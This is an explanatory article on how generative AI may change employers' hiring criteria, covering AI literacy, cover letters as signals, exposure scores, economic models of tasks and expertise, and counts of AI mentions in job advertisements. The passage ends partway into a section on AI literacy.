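# How generative AI changes what employers look for: AI literacy, writing skills and the number of jobs

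## What hiring criteria are and why generative AI could change them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The most important kind for office work is the large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from a large amount of text and can draft a letter, summarise a report or write code. Most people first used one after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use. ChatGPT could do in seconds some of the work that employers had been paying people to do. Economists soon began to ask whether employers would look for people who can use the new tools, whether they would still care how well an applicant writes, and whether they would hire fewer people.

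### Jobs, tasks and guesses

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Dodini and Smith give the example of a medical records technician, who compiles patients' records, documents their treatment, codes the data under standard classifications and reviews the files for completeness. Similarly, a hypothetical marketing assistant at a small agency spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week drafting copy (the text of advertisements, emails and web pages), 12 hours checking the facts in it and 8 hours dealing with clients.

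A hiring criterion is anything an employer uses to choose among applicants. Employers cannot watch every applicant do the job for a year, so they have to guess from limited information who would do it well. Some criteria appear in the job advertisement, such as a degree, two years' experience or "excellent written communication". Employers apply others only during selection, and applicants may never hear of them, as when a recruiter rejects every letter with a spelling mistake. Researchers can collect millions of stated criteria from the text of advertisements, but to find the unstated ones they have to run experiments or question recruiters.

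Suppose the agency now has a language model write the first draft. Drafting falls from 20 hours to 8, because the assistant only briefs the model and edits the result. Checking rises from 12 hours to 16, because a model can put a wrong price or a non-existent product feature into a fluent paragraph. Dealing with clients still takes 8 hours. The same work now takes 32 hours, half of which is checking. The agency used to need someone who could write good copy from scratch, but it now has more reason to look for someone who notices errors.

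Everything in this example is well within what the technology can do in 2026. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses as its standard a system that can reason, plan, browse the web and carry out multi-step work in ordinary office software, with the worker's own access.

Firms' use of AI is growing fast but is far from universal. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the period to 4 October 2026, 24.6% had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. The software developer Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share was about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use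 AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to the federal statistical office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). Higher figures usually come from narrower groups. Ramp, a spending platform for businesses, recorded a payment for AI by 55.9% of the US firms in its sample in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares this with the Census figure but warns that the two describe different populations. All these counts cover AI of any kind. For generative AI alone, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of individuals who used it for work at about 41% in November 2025.

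### Two kinds of AI skill, two values of writing

AI literacy is the ability to use AI tools in ordinary work and to judge their output. An agency looks for it when it wants an assistant to work with a language model. A software company that wants someone to build such a model looks for AI development skills, such as machine-learning programming. Few people have AI development skills, and employers have competed for those who do for years. Employers might come to expect AI literacy of nearly everyone, as happened with word processing.

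Statistics often combine the two. A common source is Lightcast, a company that gathers job advertisements from more than 220,000 online job boards and company sites. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that Lightcast counts an advertisement as an AI job if it contains at least one skill from a broad list, ranging from technical skills to AI ethics and governance. Lightcast also revises that list every year. A rising count could therefore reflect more demand for engineers, more demand for people who can supervise a chatbot, or to some extent a longer list.

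Writing also has two kinds of value to an employer. It can be the work itself, as at the agency, which needs somebody to produce the copy it sells. It can also be evidence about an applicant. A recruiter who reads a clear, well-aimed cover letter may conclude that its author is careful, understands the job and wants it. Economists call such evidence a signal, meaning something an applicant does that reveals ability because it is harder for less able applicants to do. A language model lowers the value of writing as work where it can produce the copy. It lowers the value of writing as evidence where applicants can use it to produce their letters, even for jobs that involve little writing. A nursing home may have no use for a model in its daily care and still find that every application it receives now reads equally well.

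A skill can also remain useful for judging applicants when it matters less in the job itself. If the agency gives applicants a writing test in its own office, without AI, their prose is still good evidence of how carefully they think, even though a model will do most of the drafting once they start. So when an employer drops "excellent written communication" from an advertisement, it may be because the job involves less writing or because the employer no longer trusts applicants' letters, and readers can't tell which from the advertisement alone.

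### Fewer people or different work

The model saves the agency 8 hours per assistant per week. If the agency employs five assistants, their combined work falls from 200 hours a week to 160, which four people can do. It could then employ one assistant fewer, or keep all five and either sell more copy or give them client work that nobody had time for. Headcount, the number of people a firm or occupation employs, falls only if the agency chooses to do the same work with fewer people. Job content, meaning the tasks in a job and the skills they need, changes in either case.

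*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) makes a related distinction between reallocation and redesign in job advertisements. Reallocation is a change in the mix of jobs on offer, as when the agency advertises for fewer assistants and more account managers. Redesign is a change in the requirements within the same kind of job, as when the agency still advertises for assistants but replaces "draft copy" with "edit AI-generated copy". Counting vacancies by occupation would show only the reallocation.

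Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to actual hiring. An employer can advertise a job and hire nobody, or hire a colleague's friend without advertising. The wording may be a wish list or copied from the last advertisement. Dodini and Smith also note that Lightcast's online data under-represent farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services.

The number of job advertisements can change while headcount stays the same, for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Suppose a firm employs 100 people, 20 leave each year, and the firm advertises to replace them. If the labour market cools and only 10 leave, the firm needs half as many advertisements but still employs 100 people. This still hurts people looking for a first job, because they have half as many openings to apply for.

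### Exposure scores

To find out whether language models are changing hiring, researchers need to know which jobs the models could affect. The usual measure is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up. Most current scores descend from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI. They started with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task they asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 both gave answers, which fall into three classes:

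- no exposure, which scores 0;
- direct exposure, where a chatbot alone is enough, which scores 1;
- exposure only with additional software built on the model, which scores 0.5 in the authors' main version.

The occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores. For the marketing assistant, drafting is directly exposed and scores 1, while client meetings are not exposed and score 0. Suppose the facts to be checked are in the client's product database, which a chatbot cannot reach without extra software, so checking them scores 0.5. Weighting each task by its share of the original 40-hour week gives an exposure of (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.65. The result would be 0.5 if tasks that need extra software scored 0, and 0.8 if they scored 1.

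Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and that additional software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. About 19% of workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. Exposure was higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that one set of weights gave barbers a fairly high score. They also did not try to separate tasks in which a model helps the worker from tasks in which it replaces the worker, so the marketing assistant's 0.65 is not a 65% chance of losing the job.

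Later work has shown how much the numbers depend on the method. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models. Average exposure varied 3.6-fold depending on which model did the rating, and ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental with physical work. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate nearly 19,000 tasks, then adjusted the ratings to match how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Compared with the 2023 scores, their adjusted index counts fewer exposed workers if tasks that need extra software get half credit, and more if those tasks get none. They regard the size of that credit as a choice that no data can settle, which seems right because it depends on whether software that nobody has built yet should count today.

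An alternative is to measure what people already do with AI. Dodini and Smith use a measure that Anthropic built by matching conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. It gives medical records technicians an exposure of nearly 5%. The measure describes real behaviour, but it misses work that people do with other companies' products. It also depends on the older 2023 ratings, because Anthropic gives a task a positive value only if those ratings had already marked it as exposed. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a positive value.

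Researchers who compare more-exposed with less-exposed jobs can tolerate some of this, since they need the ranking of occupations to be right and care less about the level of exposure. But the ranking is not entirely reliable either. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures, several of them older than ChatGPT, and found that they correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another.

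A fixed score per occupation also does not change when employers redesign a job, because the task list stays the same. Wang and colleagues instead score each job advertisement. They use a language model to extract the tasks from the text, then classify each task by whether current tools could greatly shorten it. If an agency stops asking its assistants to draft copy, the job's exposure score falls, so a falling score can be a sign that employers are adapting to AI.

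### Before and after November 2022

Most studies of employment and advertisements compare the time before ChatGPT's release with the time after it. The date is convenient because the product reached everyone at once and few employers outside the industry could have planned their hiring around it. Dodini and Smith call the release a "watershed moment" that set off a wave of adoption and investment. But the tools became easy to get before firms put them to work. In Willison's chart of the Census survey, only 3% to 5% of US firms in late 2023 reported using AI to produce goods or services. A drop in hiring in early 2023 would therefore have to come from employers anticipating AI, or from something else.

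Other economic changes were also affecting hiring. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023. Higher borrowing costs discourage firms from expanding, and they hit technology companies hard because those companies had grown used to cheap borrowing. The hiring boom that followed the pandemic lockdowns was also ending. US vacancies had peaked in early 2022 and were already falling when ChatGPT appeared.

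The standard way to remove such influences is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. In the invented figures below, language models can do much of a marketing assistant's work but little of a care assistant's.

| Job advertisements (invented) | Early 2022 | Early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing assistants (more exposed) | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
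| Care assistants (less exposed) | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −150 |

Advertisements for care assistants fell by 150, and language models had little to do with that fall. The method takes that 150 as the effect of everything else that was going on, so it attributes only 150 of the 300 lost marketing advertisements to AI. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 300 to AI.

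The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they look for support in earlier years. Suppose there had been 700 advertisements for marketing assistants in 2019 and 850 for care assistants. Marketing advertisements then rose by 300 in the boom and fell by 300 afterwards, while care advertisements rose by 150 and fell by 150, so both returned to their 2019 levels. The calculation would still give an estimate of −150, but all of it would come from the end of the boom.

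Real cases are rarely so clear, and researchers disagree about them. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet, who argue that the fall in entry-level hiring may reflect broader economic forces rather than AI. Dodini and Smith address part of the problem by comparing more-exposed with less-exposed occupations in the same industry, so that a slump in technology hiring is not mistaken for an effect of AI. This does not account for other differences within an industry. For example, a hospital that is short of money may stop hiring marketing staff long before it stops hiring nurses, whether or not it uses a language model.

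## What economic theory predicts about skills, writing and headcount

Language models could reduce advertisements for marketing assistants by more than advertisements for care assistants in three ways. Agencies may need fewer hours of drafting, they may want different people for the work that remains, or they may have stopped trusting applicants' letters and started to hire in some other way. Economists have a model for each possibility. Models of tasks and expertise treat writing as part of the job, while signalling models treat it as evidence about applicants, so evidence for one explanation does not count against the others.

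### Tasks: fewer hours per campaign, perhaps more campaigns

Suppose a team at the agency spends 100 hours on one campaign, 40 on drafting and 60 on research, checking and client meetings. If a language model cuts drafting to 10 hours and the other work still takes 60, the campaign takes 70 hours, and drafting falls from 40% of the work to 14%.

The size of the team depends on how many campaigns the agency sells. If labour is its only cost and its price changes in proportion to that cost, the price falls by 30%. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, sales are multiplied by 0.7^(−e). Total hours are the hours per campaign times the number of campaigns, so they are multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7^(−e), or 0.7^(1−e). If weekly hours per person don't change, headcount changes by the same factor.

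| | Campaigns sold | Total hours | Drafting hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| e = 0.5 | 1.20 | 84 | 12 | 72 |
| e = 1 | 1.43 | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| e = 2 | 2.04 | 143 | 20 | 122 |

Headcount falls by 16% when e is 0.5, stays the same when e is 1, and rises by 43% when e is 2. Drafting hours fall by about half or more in all three cases. To keep drafting hours unchanged, the agency would have to sell four times as many campaigns, which takes an elasticity of about 3.9. The model's prediction about job content is therefore much firmer than its prediction about headcount.

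Growing sales have outweighed automation before. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* points out that employment in textiles, steel and car-making grew strongly during many decades of very fast productivity growth. The VoxEU column *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains why, using the example of cloth. In the early 19th century the average adult had one set of clothing, because cloth was expensive and families made much of it at home. When machines cut the price, people bought much more. Later, demand grew too slowly to make up for the labour that machines saved, and employment fell. Because elasticity was high at first and low later, a constant e is only an approximation. Nobody knows whether demand for marketing copy is now at the early, elastic stage or the later one.

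The result also assumes that labour is the only cost. If wages are half the agency's costs and nothing else gets cheaper, the price falls by 15% instead of 30%. Headcount then holds steady only if e is about 2.2, and at e = 2 it falls by 3% instead of rising by 43%. If the agency keeps the whole saving as profit, clients buy no more than before, and total hours fall by 30% whatever the elasticity.

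The elasticity for a single agency also differs from the elasticity for the whole trade. One agency that cuts its price can take clients from its rivals, but the whole trade can grow only if clients buy more advertising. A researcher who studies only the firms that adopt AI could therefore find them growing while total employment in the trade shrinks. Demand for some services can also grow without a price cut when incomes rise. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that as households get richer, they may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care.

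The agency also saves no hours until it changes how it works. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. A team can have 40 exposed hours per campaign and still draft everything without AI.

The threshold of e = 1 applies when AI speeds up people's tasks. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) instead simulates a labour market in which AI workers fill whole positions and compete with people for them. With an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula gives job growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people have work, out of an implied labour force of about 300. Reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of those lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grow enough to put AI into new positions. AI does about a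 third of the work in both cases. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show that elastic demand does not always protect jobs.

### Expertise: which part of the job AI removes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) drops the task model's assumption that one hour of work is as good as another and that anybody on the team could do any of it. It starts from two clerical jobs in which software took over much of the routine work between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Over that period, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14 to $12.

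In their explanation, Autor and Thompson assume that someone with the expertise to do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round. They also assume that everyone in a job must be able to do all of its tasks that machines do not. Professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

For inventory clerks, software removed the hardest tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and left counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do the remaining tasks, and competition from these new entrants held pay down. For accounting clerks, software removed filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations. Autor and Thompson argue that fewer people then qualify, even though the reconciliations are no harder than before, because a job made up mostly of hard tasks excludes less expert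 workers. A clerk who was slow at reconciliations could still be useful when they took up one day a week, but not when they take up four.

For writing jobs, the effect depends on whether drafting is the hard part of the work. An agency may have hired a junior assistant mainly for their clean prose. Once a model writes the prose, the agency can consider applicants who write poorly but are organised and good with clients, and it can probably pay them less. A senior copywriter may be valuable for working out what a client should tell its customers, while drafting is the routine part of the job. If a model takes over the drafting, the job becomes more selective. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, make the same point about proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. One tool could therefore lead employers to ask less of applicants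 for some writing jobs and more for others.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, to avoid relying on anyone's opinion of the work. A task counts as more expert if its description uses rare words specific to a field, such as plumbing or ornithology. They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Where expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Employment moved in the opposite direction to expertise requirements. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank. An occupation can therefore lose jobs because there is less to do or because fewer people can do what is left, and the two effects can reinforce or offset each other.

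The evidence fits the theory, but another explanation is possible. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, which corresponds to an elasticity below 1 in the task model. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming an elasticity above 1, though they acknowledge that the alternative is plausible. Average pay can also mislead here, because it rises when less expert clerks leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise.

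Autor and Thompson place all expertise on a single scale. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, divide it into manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. In their model, AI can make everyone faster at a task (augmentation), do the task outright (automation), or lower the skill the task requires (simplification). For example, AI that lets a weak writer produce acceptable copy simplifies drafting.

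They used a US survey that has followed one group of people since 1979 to estimate how skills translate into pay. They then had several language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each of 19,530 tasks, under assumptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Writing came out among the skills that AI simplifies most, along with time management, judgement and critical thinking. Repair and installation came out as the least simplified. In the moderate case, verbal skill loses more of its value than any other, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. Among college subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value and engineering gains. The gap between high and low earners also narrows, and the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of wages falls by 24%.

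Simplification lets more people into an occupation, which raises employment and holds down pay, while automation lowers employment by leaving less for them to do. Management analysts face a good deal of both, and in the model their employment falls 3% and their wages stay flat. AI can do all 12 of the tasks listed for telemarketers, and their employment falls sharply. Employment in copywriting could rise or fall, depending on whether a person still has to produce the copy with AI's help. That can change within a few years as the tools improve, so a writing job might first open up to weaker writers and then disappear.

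Althoff and Reichardt cannot estimate how many jobs the whole economy would lose, because their model has no unemployment and everyone who leaves one occupation finds work in another. Their ratings of what AI can do also come from AI models, including the now dated GPT-4o. They checked the simplification ratings against job advertisements. Before 2022, the wording of advertisements followed the same trend in all occupations. After that, specialised vocabulary became rarer in occupations with more predicted simplification, and by early 2026 the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of simplification. The model implies this change, but it would also appear if employers in those occupations had simply started writing their advertisements in plainer language.

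### Signalling: what a cover letter used to cost

Neither model so far explains why a nursing home that has no use for writing might still read cover letters closely. It might do so because a letter can signal ability. This idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) and depends on the assumption that able people can produce the signal more easily.

Suppose a careful letter tailored to one job takes an able applicant 1 hour and a weak one 4 hours, because the weak applicant has to hunt for relevant experience and rewrite every paragraph. A callback is worth 2 hours of effort to either of them. The able applicant gains the equivalent of 1 hour by writing the letter, while the weak applicant would lose 2 and so doesn't write one. A recruiter who starts out believing that good letters come from able people will then hire some of the writers and find that it is true. Spence calls such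 beliefs self-confirming. The letter works as a signal even if writing it has nothing to do with the job, because a callback is worth more than the able applicant's 1 hour and less than the weak applicant's 4.

If a language model cuts the writing time to 3 minutes for the able applicant and 6 minutes for the weak one, the weak applicant still needs twice as long. But 6 minutes is far below 2 hours, so both write, and the recruiter gets two good letters and learns nothing from them.

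The recruiter could try to restore the old gap by asking for 30 documents. At 3 minutes each for the able applicant and 6 for the weak one, these would take 1.5 and 3 hours, and applying would again be worthwhile only for the able applicant. But no recruiter wants to read 30 documents per applicant, and a language model can write all 30 from one request, so the extra documents would add hardly any work for applicants. Employers have more reason to use something that AI does not make easy, such as a supervised test, a day's trial or a longer interview.

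Losing a signal can benefit some workers, or even all of them. In Spence's example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other a productivity of 2, and a given amount of education costs the more productive group half as much. Suppose the groups are equal in size. Without a signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With one, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus the cost of their education. If that cost is 0.6, they end up with 1.4, so both groups would be better off without the signal. But if only one worker in ten is in the more productive group, the average wage is 1.1, and losing the signal reduces what those workers end up with from 1.4 to 1.1. Cover letters seem closer to this second case, because writing one takes much less than earning a degree, so able applicants save little when the signal disappears. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin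 and Silbert, 2025) estimates a model of this kind from freelancers' job applications.

Spence also noted that the same thing can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another. If good nurses never found it easier than bad ones to write a good cover letter, a hospital loses no information about applicants when the letters all start to look alike.

### Muddled information: a letter that measures something else

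The letter in the example above ends up carrying no information, but it could instead carry information about a different ability. In Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action to impress. When the stakes rise or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, what an observer sees reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Language models could have this effect on letters, which they make much easier to manipulate.

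Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) puts this in a formula that suits the recruiter's problem:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the quality of the letter the recruiter sees, η is the quality the applicant would produce naturally, and γ is the applicant's gaming ability. The term m is how easy letters are to manipulate and β is how much weight the recruiter gives them, and both are the same for every applicant.

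In a made-up example, Ana has a natural quality of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and Ben has 5 and 4. Without AI, m is 0 and their letters score 6 and 5, so the recruiter prefers Ana, the better writer. With AI, m is 0.5. If the recruiter gives letters full weight (β = 1), Ana scores 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 and Ben scores 5 + 2 = 7, so Ben comes first because he is better at using the tool. If the recruiter announces that letters will count for only half as much (β = 0.5), applicants put less effort into polishing them, and Ana leads again with 6.25 to Ben's 6.

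Frankel and Kartik's main result is that a decision-maker gets more accurate decisions by giving a manipulable signal less weight than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, someone who ignores manipulation would use a weight of 1, and someone who keeps adjusting to new data would settle at 0.7. The best weight is about 0.6, but the decision-maker has to commit to it in advance, because a higher weight will always look better once the data are in.

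The advice works only if applicants respond to the individual recruiter's rule. Google can change how websites behave by changing its search rankings, but a small agency that discounts letters won't change how applicants behave if they use AI to send similar letters to 200 employers. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that one bank that underuses credit scores only puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors.

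Gaming ability covers several things that an employer would regard very differently. The slides for Frankel and Kartik's talk *Improving Information* list skill at manipulation, how much a person stands to gain, and willingness to cheat. A polished letter might come from someone who is good with AI, someone who badly wants the job, or someone who used AI to invent two years of experience.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) interprets gaming ability in the age of generative AI as proficiency with AI. If it is mostly that, an agency that wants AI literacy might be right to prefer Ben. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general condition, that manipulation can improve a prediction when the people who find it easiest are also the ones with the outcome the observer wants. In Brazil, similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes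 school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. *Stakes and Signals* reports that the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at university, although the gap between rich and poor students widened, which fits with wealthy students preparing for the exam. However, preparing for an exam probably teaches students something, while asking a model for a letter may teach an applicant very little.

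Employers could also make the evidence harder to game, for instance by screening out letters that AI wrote. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that the effect on gaming depends on what the evaluation is used for. If it sets a price, such as a wage, partly cleaning up the measure can increase gaming, because the market trusts it more and manipulating it becomes more rewarding. If the evaluation ranks people for a fixed number of places, cleaning up the measure never increases gaming. Screening therefore makes more sense for choosing the best five applicants to interview than for setting starting pay.

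### Results that would count against each model

The task model can fit either a rise or a fall in headcount, depending on the elasticity of demand, so researchers also need data on prices and sales to test it. In firms that use AI for drafting, drafting should take up a smaller share of the job, and employment should hold up best in services whose clients buy much more when the price falls. If those services lost as many jobs as others after the same saving in hours and the same price cut, the model would be wrong about what drives headcount.

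The expertise argument leads to a prediction that is easier to disprove: pay and employment should move in opposite directions, after accounting for how many tasks a job has lost. Where drafting was the hardest part of a job and AI now does it, employers should lower their requirements, pay less relative to other jobs, and employ more people. It would count against the argument if employers raised requirements and pay in those jobs, or if pay and headcount fell together in jobs that lost few tasks. In Althoff and Reichardt's version, strong verbal skill should also lose value relative to strong mathematical skill, which can be checked directly in wage data.

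Spence's model predicts that once applicants have language models, letters closely tailored to the advertised job should win fewer extra callbacks and stop predicting who does the job well. If letters written with AI predicted performance as well as letters did before 2022, that would count against the model. Frankel and Kartik's "Muddled Information" allows letters to keep some predictive power, but for a different skill. An employer could check by giving new hires two writing tasks, one with AI and one without. If their application letters predicted only the results with AI, that would support Frankel and Kartik's account. If the letters predicted the unaided results as well as letters used to, language models would not have muddled the signal.

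## Job advertisements: how many ask for AI skills

Testing any of these models takes data on what employers want, and job advertisements are the largest source. The simplest measure is the share that mention AI. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts it at 2.5% for the United States in 2025, up 55% in a year. (The AI Index is Stanford University's annual collection of statistics about AI.) Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, counted 4.2% at the end of 2025. Its *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), a regular set of charts, shows 4.9% at the end of February 2026, and its May edition shows 5.4% at the end of April. By June, Indeed Hiring Lab's figure was 5.9%, well above the previous peak of 3.3% in 2022.

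Both organisations report fast growth from a low level. Their estimates of the level differ because they search for different words in different sets of advertisements.

### Why the counts differ

Timing explains a little of the gap. Lightcast's figure covers all of 2025, while Indeed's is a seven-day average from December, which will be higher in a year of growth. But for Spain, Lightcast found 3.3% in 2025, while Indeed Hiring Lab found 9% in the middle of that year. Indeed's figure is nearly three times Lightcast's in Spain but less than twice Lightcast's in the United States, so no single ratio converts one into the other.

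The word lists affect the counts more. Lightcast looks for skills, such as machine learning or natural language processing, while Indeed looks for any of 591 keywords, including "AI" itself. Of the advertisements that Indeed Hiring Lab flagged between July 2024 and June 2025, nearly 74% used the term "AI" and only 2% named ChatGPT. An employer who writes "we are an AI-first company" therefore adds to Indeed's count without asking applicants for AI skills. Lightcast's count also includes vague terms, and demand for its broad "Artificial Intelligence" group of skills nearly doubled in a year.

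Indeed's researchers extracted the words around each AI term in several hundred thousand advertisements and used software to group the advertisements by theme, with each in only one category. About 52% concerned building AI or using it directly. Another 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it to recruit, as when a restaurant directed applicants to an automated hiring service. About 1% were for drivers whose employers use AI to match trucks with loads. Roughly a quarter had no clear theme. If the same proportions held in June 2026, about 3.1% of US advertisements would have concerned building or using AI, which is close to Lightcast's figure. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the proportions are a year older than the total.

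The proportions also vary widely between occupations. About 70% of the AI mentions for nurses and medical technicians were about recruitment tools, as were 95% of those in food preparation. A nursing home that mentions AI in an advertisement is most likely describing how it will handle applications.

This has since distorted the count in Ontario. Since the start of 2026, employers there with at least 25 employees have had to say in their advertisements whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. The share of Ontario advertisements with AI terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. It rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks, and by 10 percentage points or more in 40 of them. In the rest of Canada, which had no such rule, the share rose from 4% to 12%, partly because large retailers put the same disclosure in their advertisements everywhere. The average for nine other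 advanced economies was 7%. Indeed now treats its Ontario figure mainly as a measure of how employers recruit, rather than of demand for AI skills. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) instead counts advertisements that require AI skills, and puts Canada at 3.5% in 2025, up from 1.6% in 2024.

The share also depends on whose advertisements are sampled. In Australia, *AI mentions rise in Australian job ads, Indeed says* (Williams, 2026) reports a share of 6.2% on Indeed. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* (October 2026) reports that AI-related jobs make up 1.10% of new advertisements on Employment Hero, a payroll and hiring platform that mostly serves smaller firms. The two companies may define an AI job differently, but the gap is consistent with large firms accounting for most of the demand. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 95% of employers on the site had no AI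 advertisements, and that 1% of companies accounted for 90% of all AI advertisements. A national share of 5% is therefore a poor guide to the typical employer, and it could change noticeably if a few hundred large companies changed their standard text.

Finally, the share of advertisements that mention AI can rise because other advertisements disappear. For every 100 advertisements on Indeed in the United States in February 2020, there were about 160 at the height of the hiring boom in early 2022, and 3.3% of them, or 5.3, mentioned AI. At the end of 2025 there were 106, and 4.2% of them, or 4.5, mentioned AI. The share had reached a record while the number of AI advertisements was still below its 2022 peak. By June 2026 the total had slipped to 101, but 5.9% of them, or 6.0, mentioned AI, so the number had probably passed its 2022 peak too.

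The two peaks consist of different jobs. Indeed attributes the rise that ended in early 2022 to older kinds of AI, such as machine learning in data and computer science roles. The share fell when hiring for those roles fell, then began to climb again in mid-2023 as employers started to ask for generative AI skills.

### Which jobs mention AI

In December 2025, 45% of US advertisements for data and analytics jobs on Indeed mentioned AI, more than in any other field. The share was 20% or more in each of software development, IT systems and scientific research. During 2025 it grew from 8.4% to 14.9% in marketing and from 4.4% to 8.8% in human resources. In accounting it was about 6%.

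The marketing figure is more convincing evidence of demand for AI skills than the human resources figure, given the earlier breakdown of what employers meant. More than 60% of the AI mentions in marketing were about building or using AI, and most of those employers presumably wanted people to use it, since few marketing departments build models. Applying that percentage to the December share suggests that roughly one marketing advertisement in eleven mentioned building or using AI. In human resources, more than 40% of AI mentions referred to AI-powered services and tools, such as chatbots, rather than to the employee's own work with a model, so some of the doubling there may reflect what firms sell or have installed.

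Advertisements that mention AI have also increased in fields where total advertisements fell. At the end of 2025, Indeed had 45% more technology advertisements that mentioned AI than in February 2020, but 34% fewer technology advertisements overall. It found a similar divergence in marketing, human resources, banking, project management and accounting. Part of this is probably employers shifting hiring towards AI work, and part is employers adding a line about AI to jobs they would have advertised anyway. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

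Sources disagree on whether most demand for AI skills is now outside technology. Lightcast reports that most advertisements asking for AI skills are for jobs outside IT, and that their share is growing. The Jerusalem Post's *63% of roles requiring AI understanding are not in tech at all* lists human resources managers, physical therapists and truck drivers among those who will need to know AI tools. But the chief economist of SEEK, an Australian job site, told Dynamic Business that most mentions of AI there are in information and communication technology.

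An occupation whose advertisements rarely mention AI can still contribute a lot to the total if it has many advertisements. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 advertisements are for technology jobs and a third of those, 20, mention AI. If 3% of the other 940 also do, that adds 28, so most advertisements that mention AI are outside technology, even though a technology advertisement is 11 times as likely to mention it. At 2%, most would be in technology. The result depends on small differences in occupations where AI mentions are rare, and those are also the occupations where a mention is least likely to be about a skill. For truck drivers, 47% of the AI mentions in Indeed's study were about matching loads, and drivers don't need to know anything about AI to accept a load.

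### AI literacy and AI development skills

Both counts mix AI literacy with AI development skills, and so does Indeed's main category, which combines building AI with using it.

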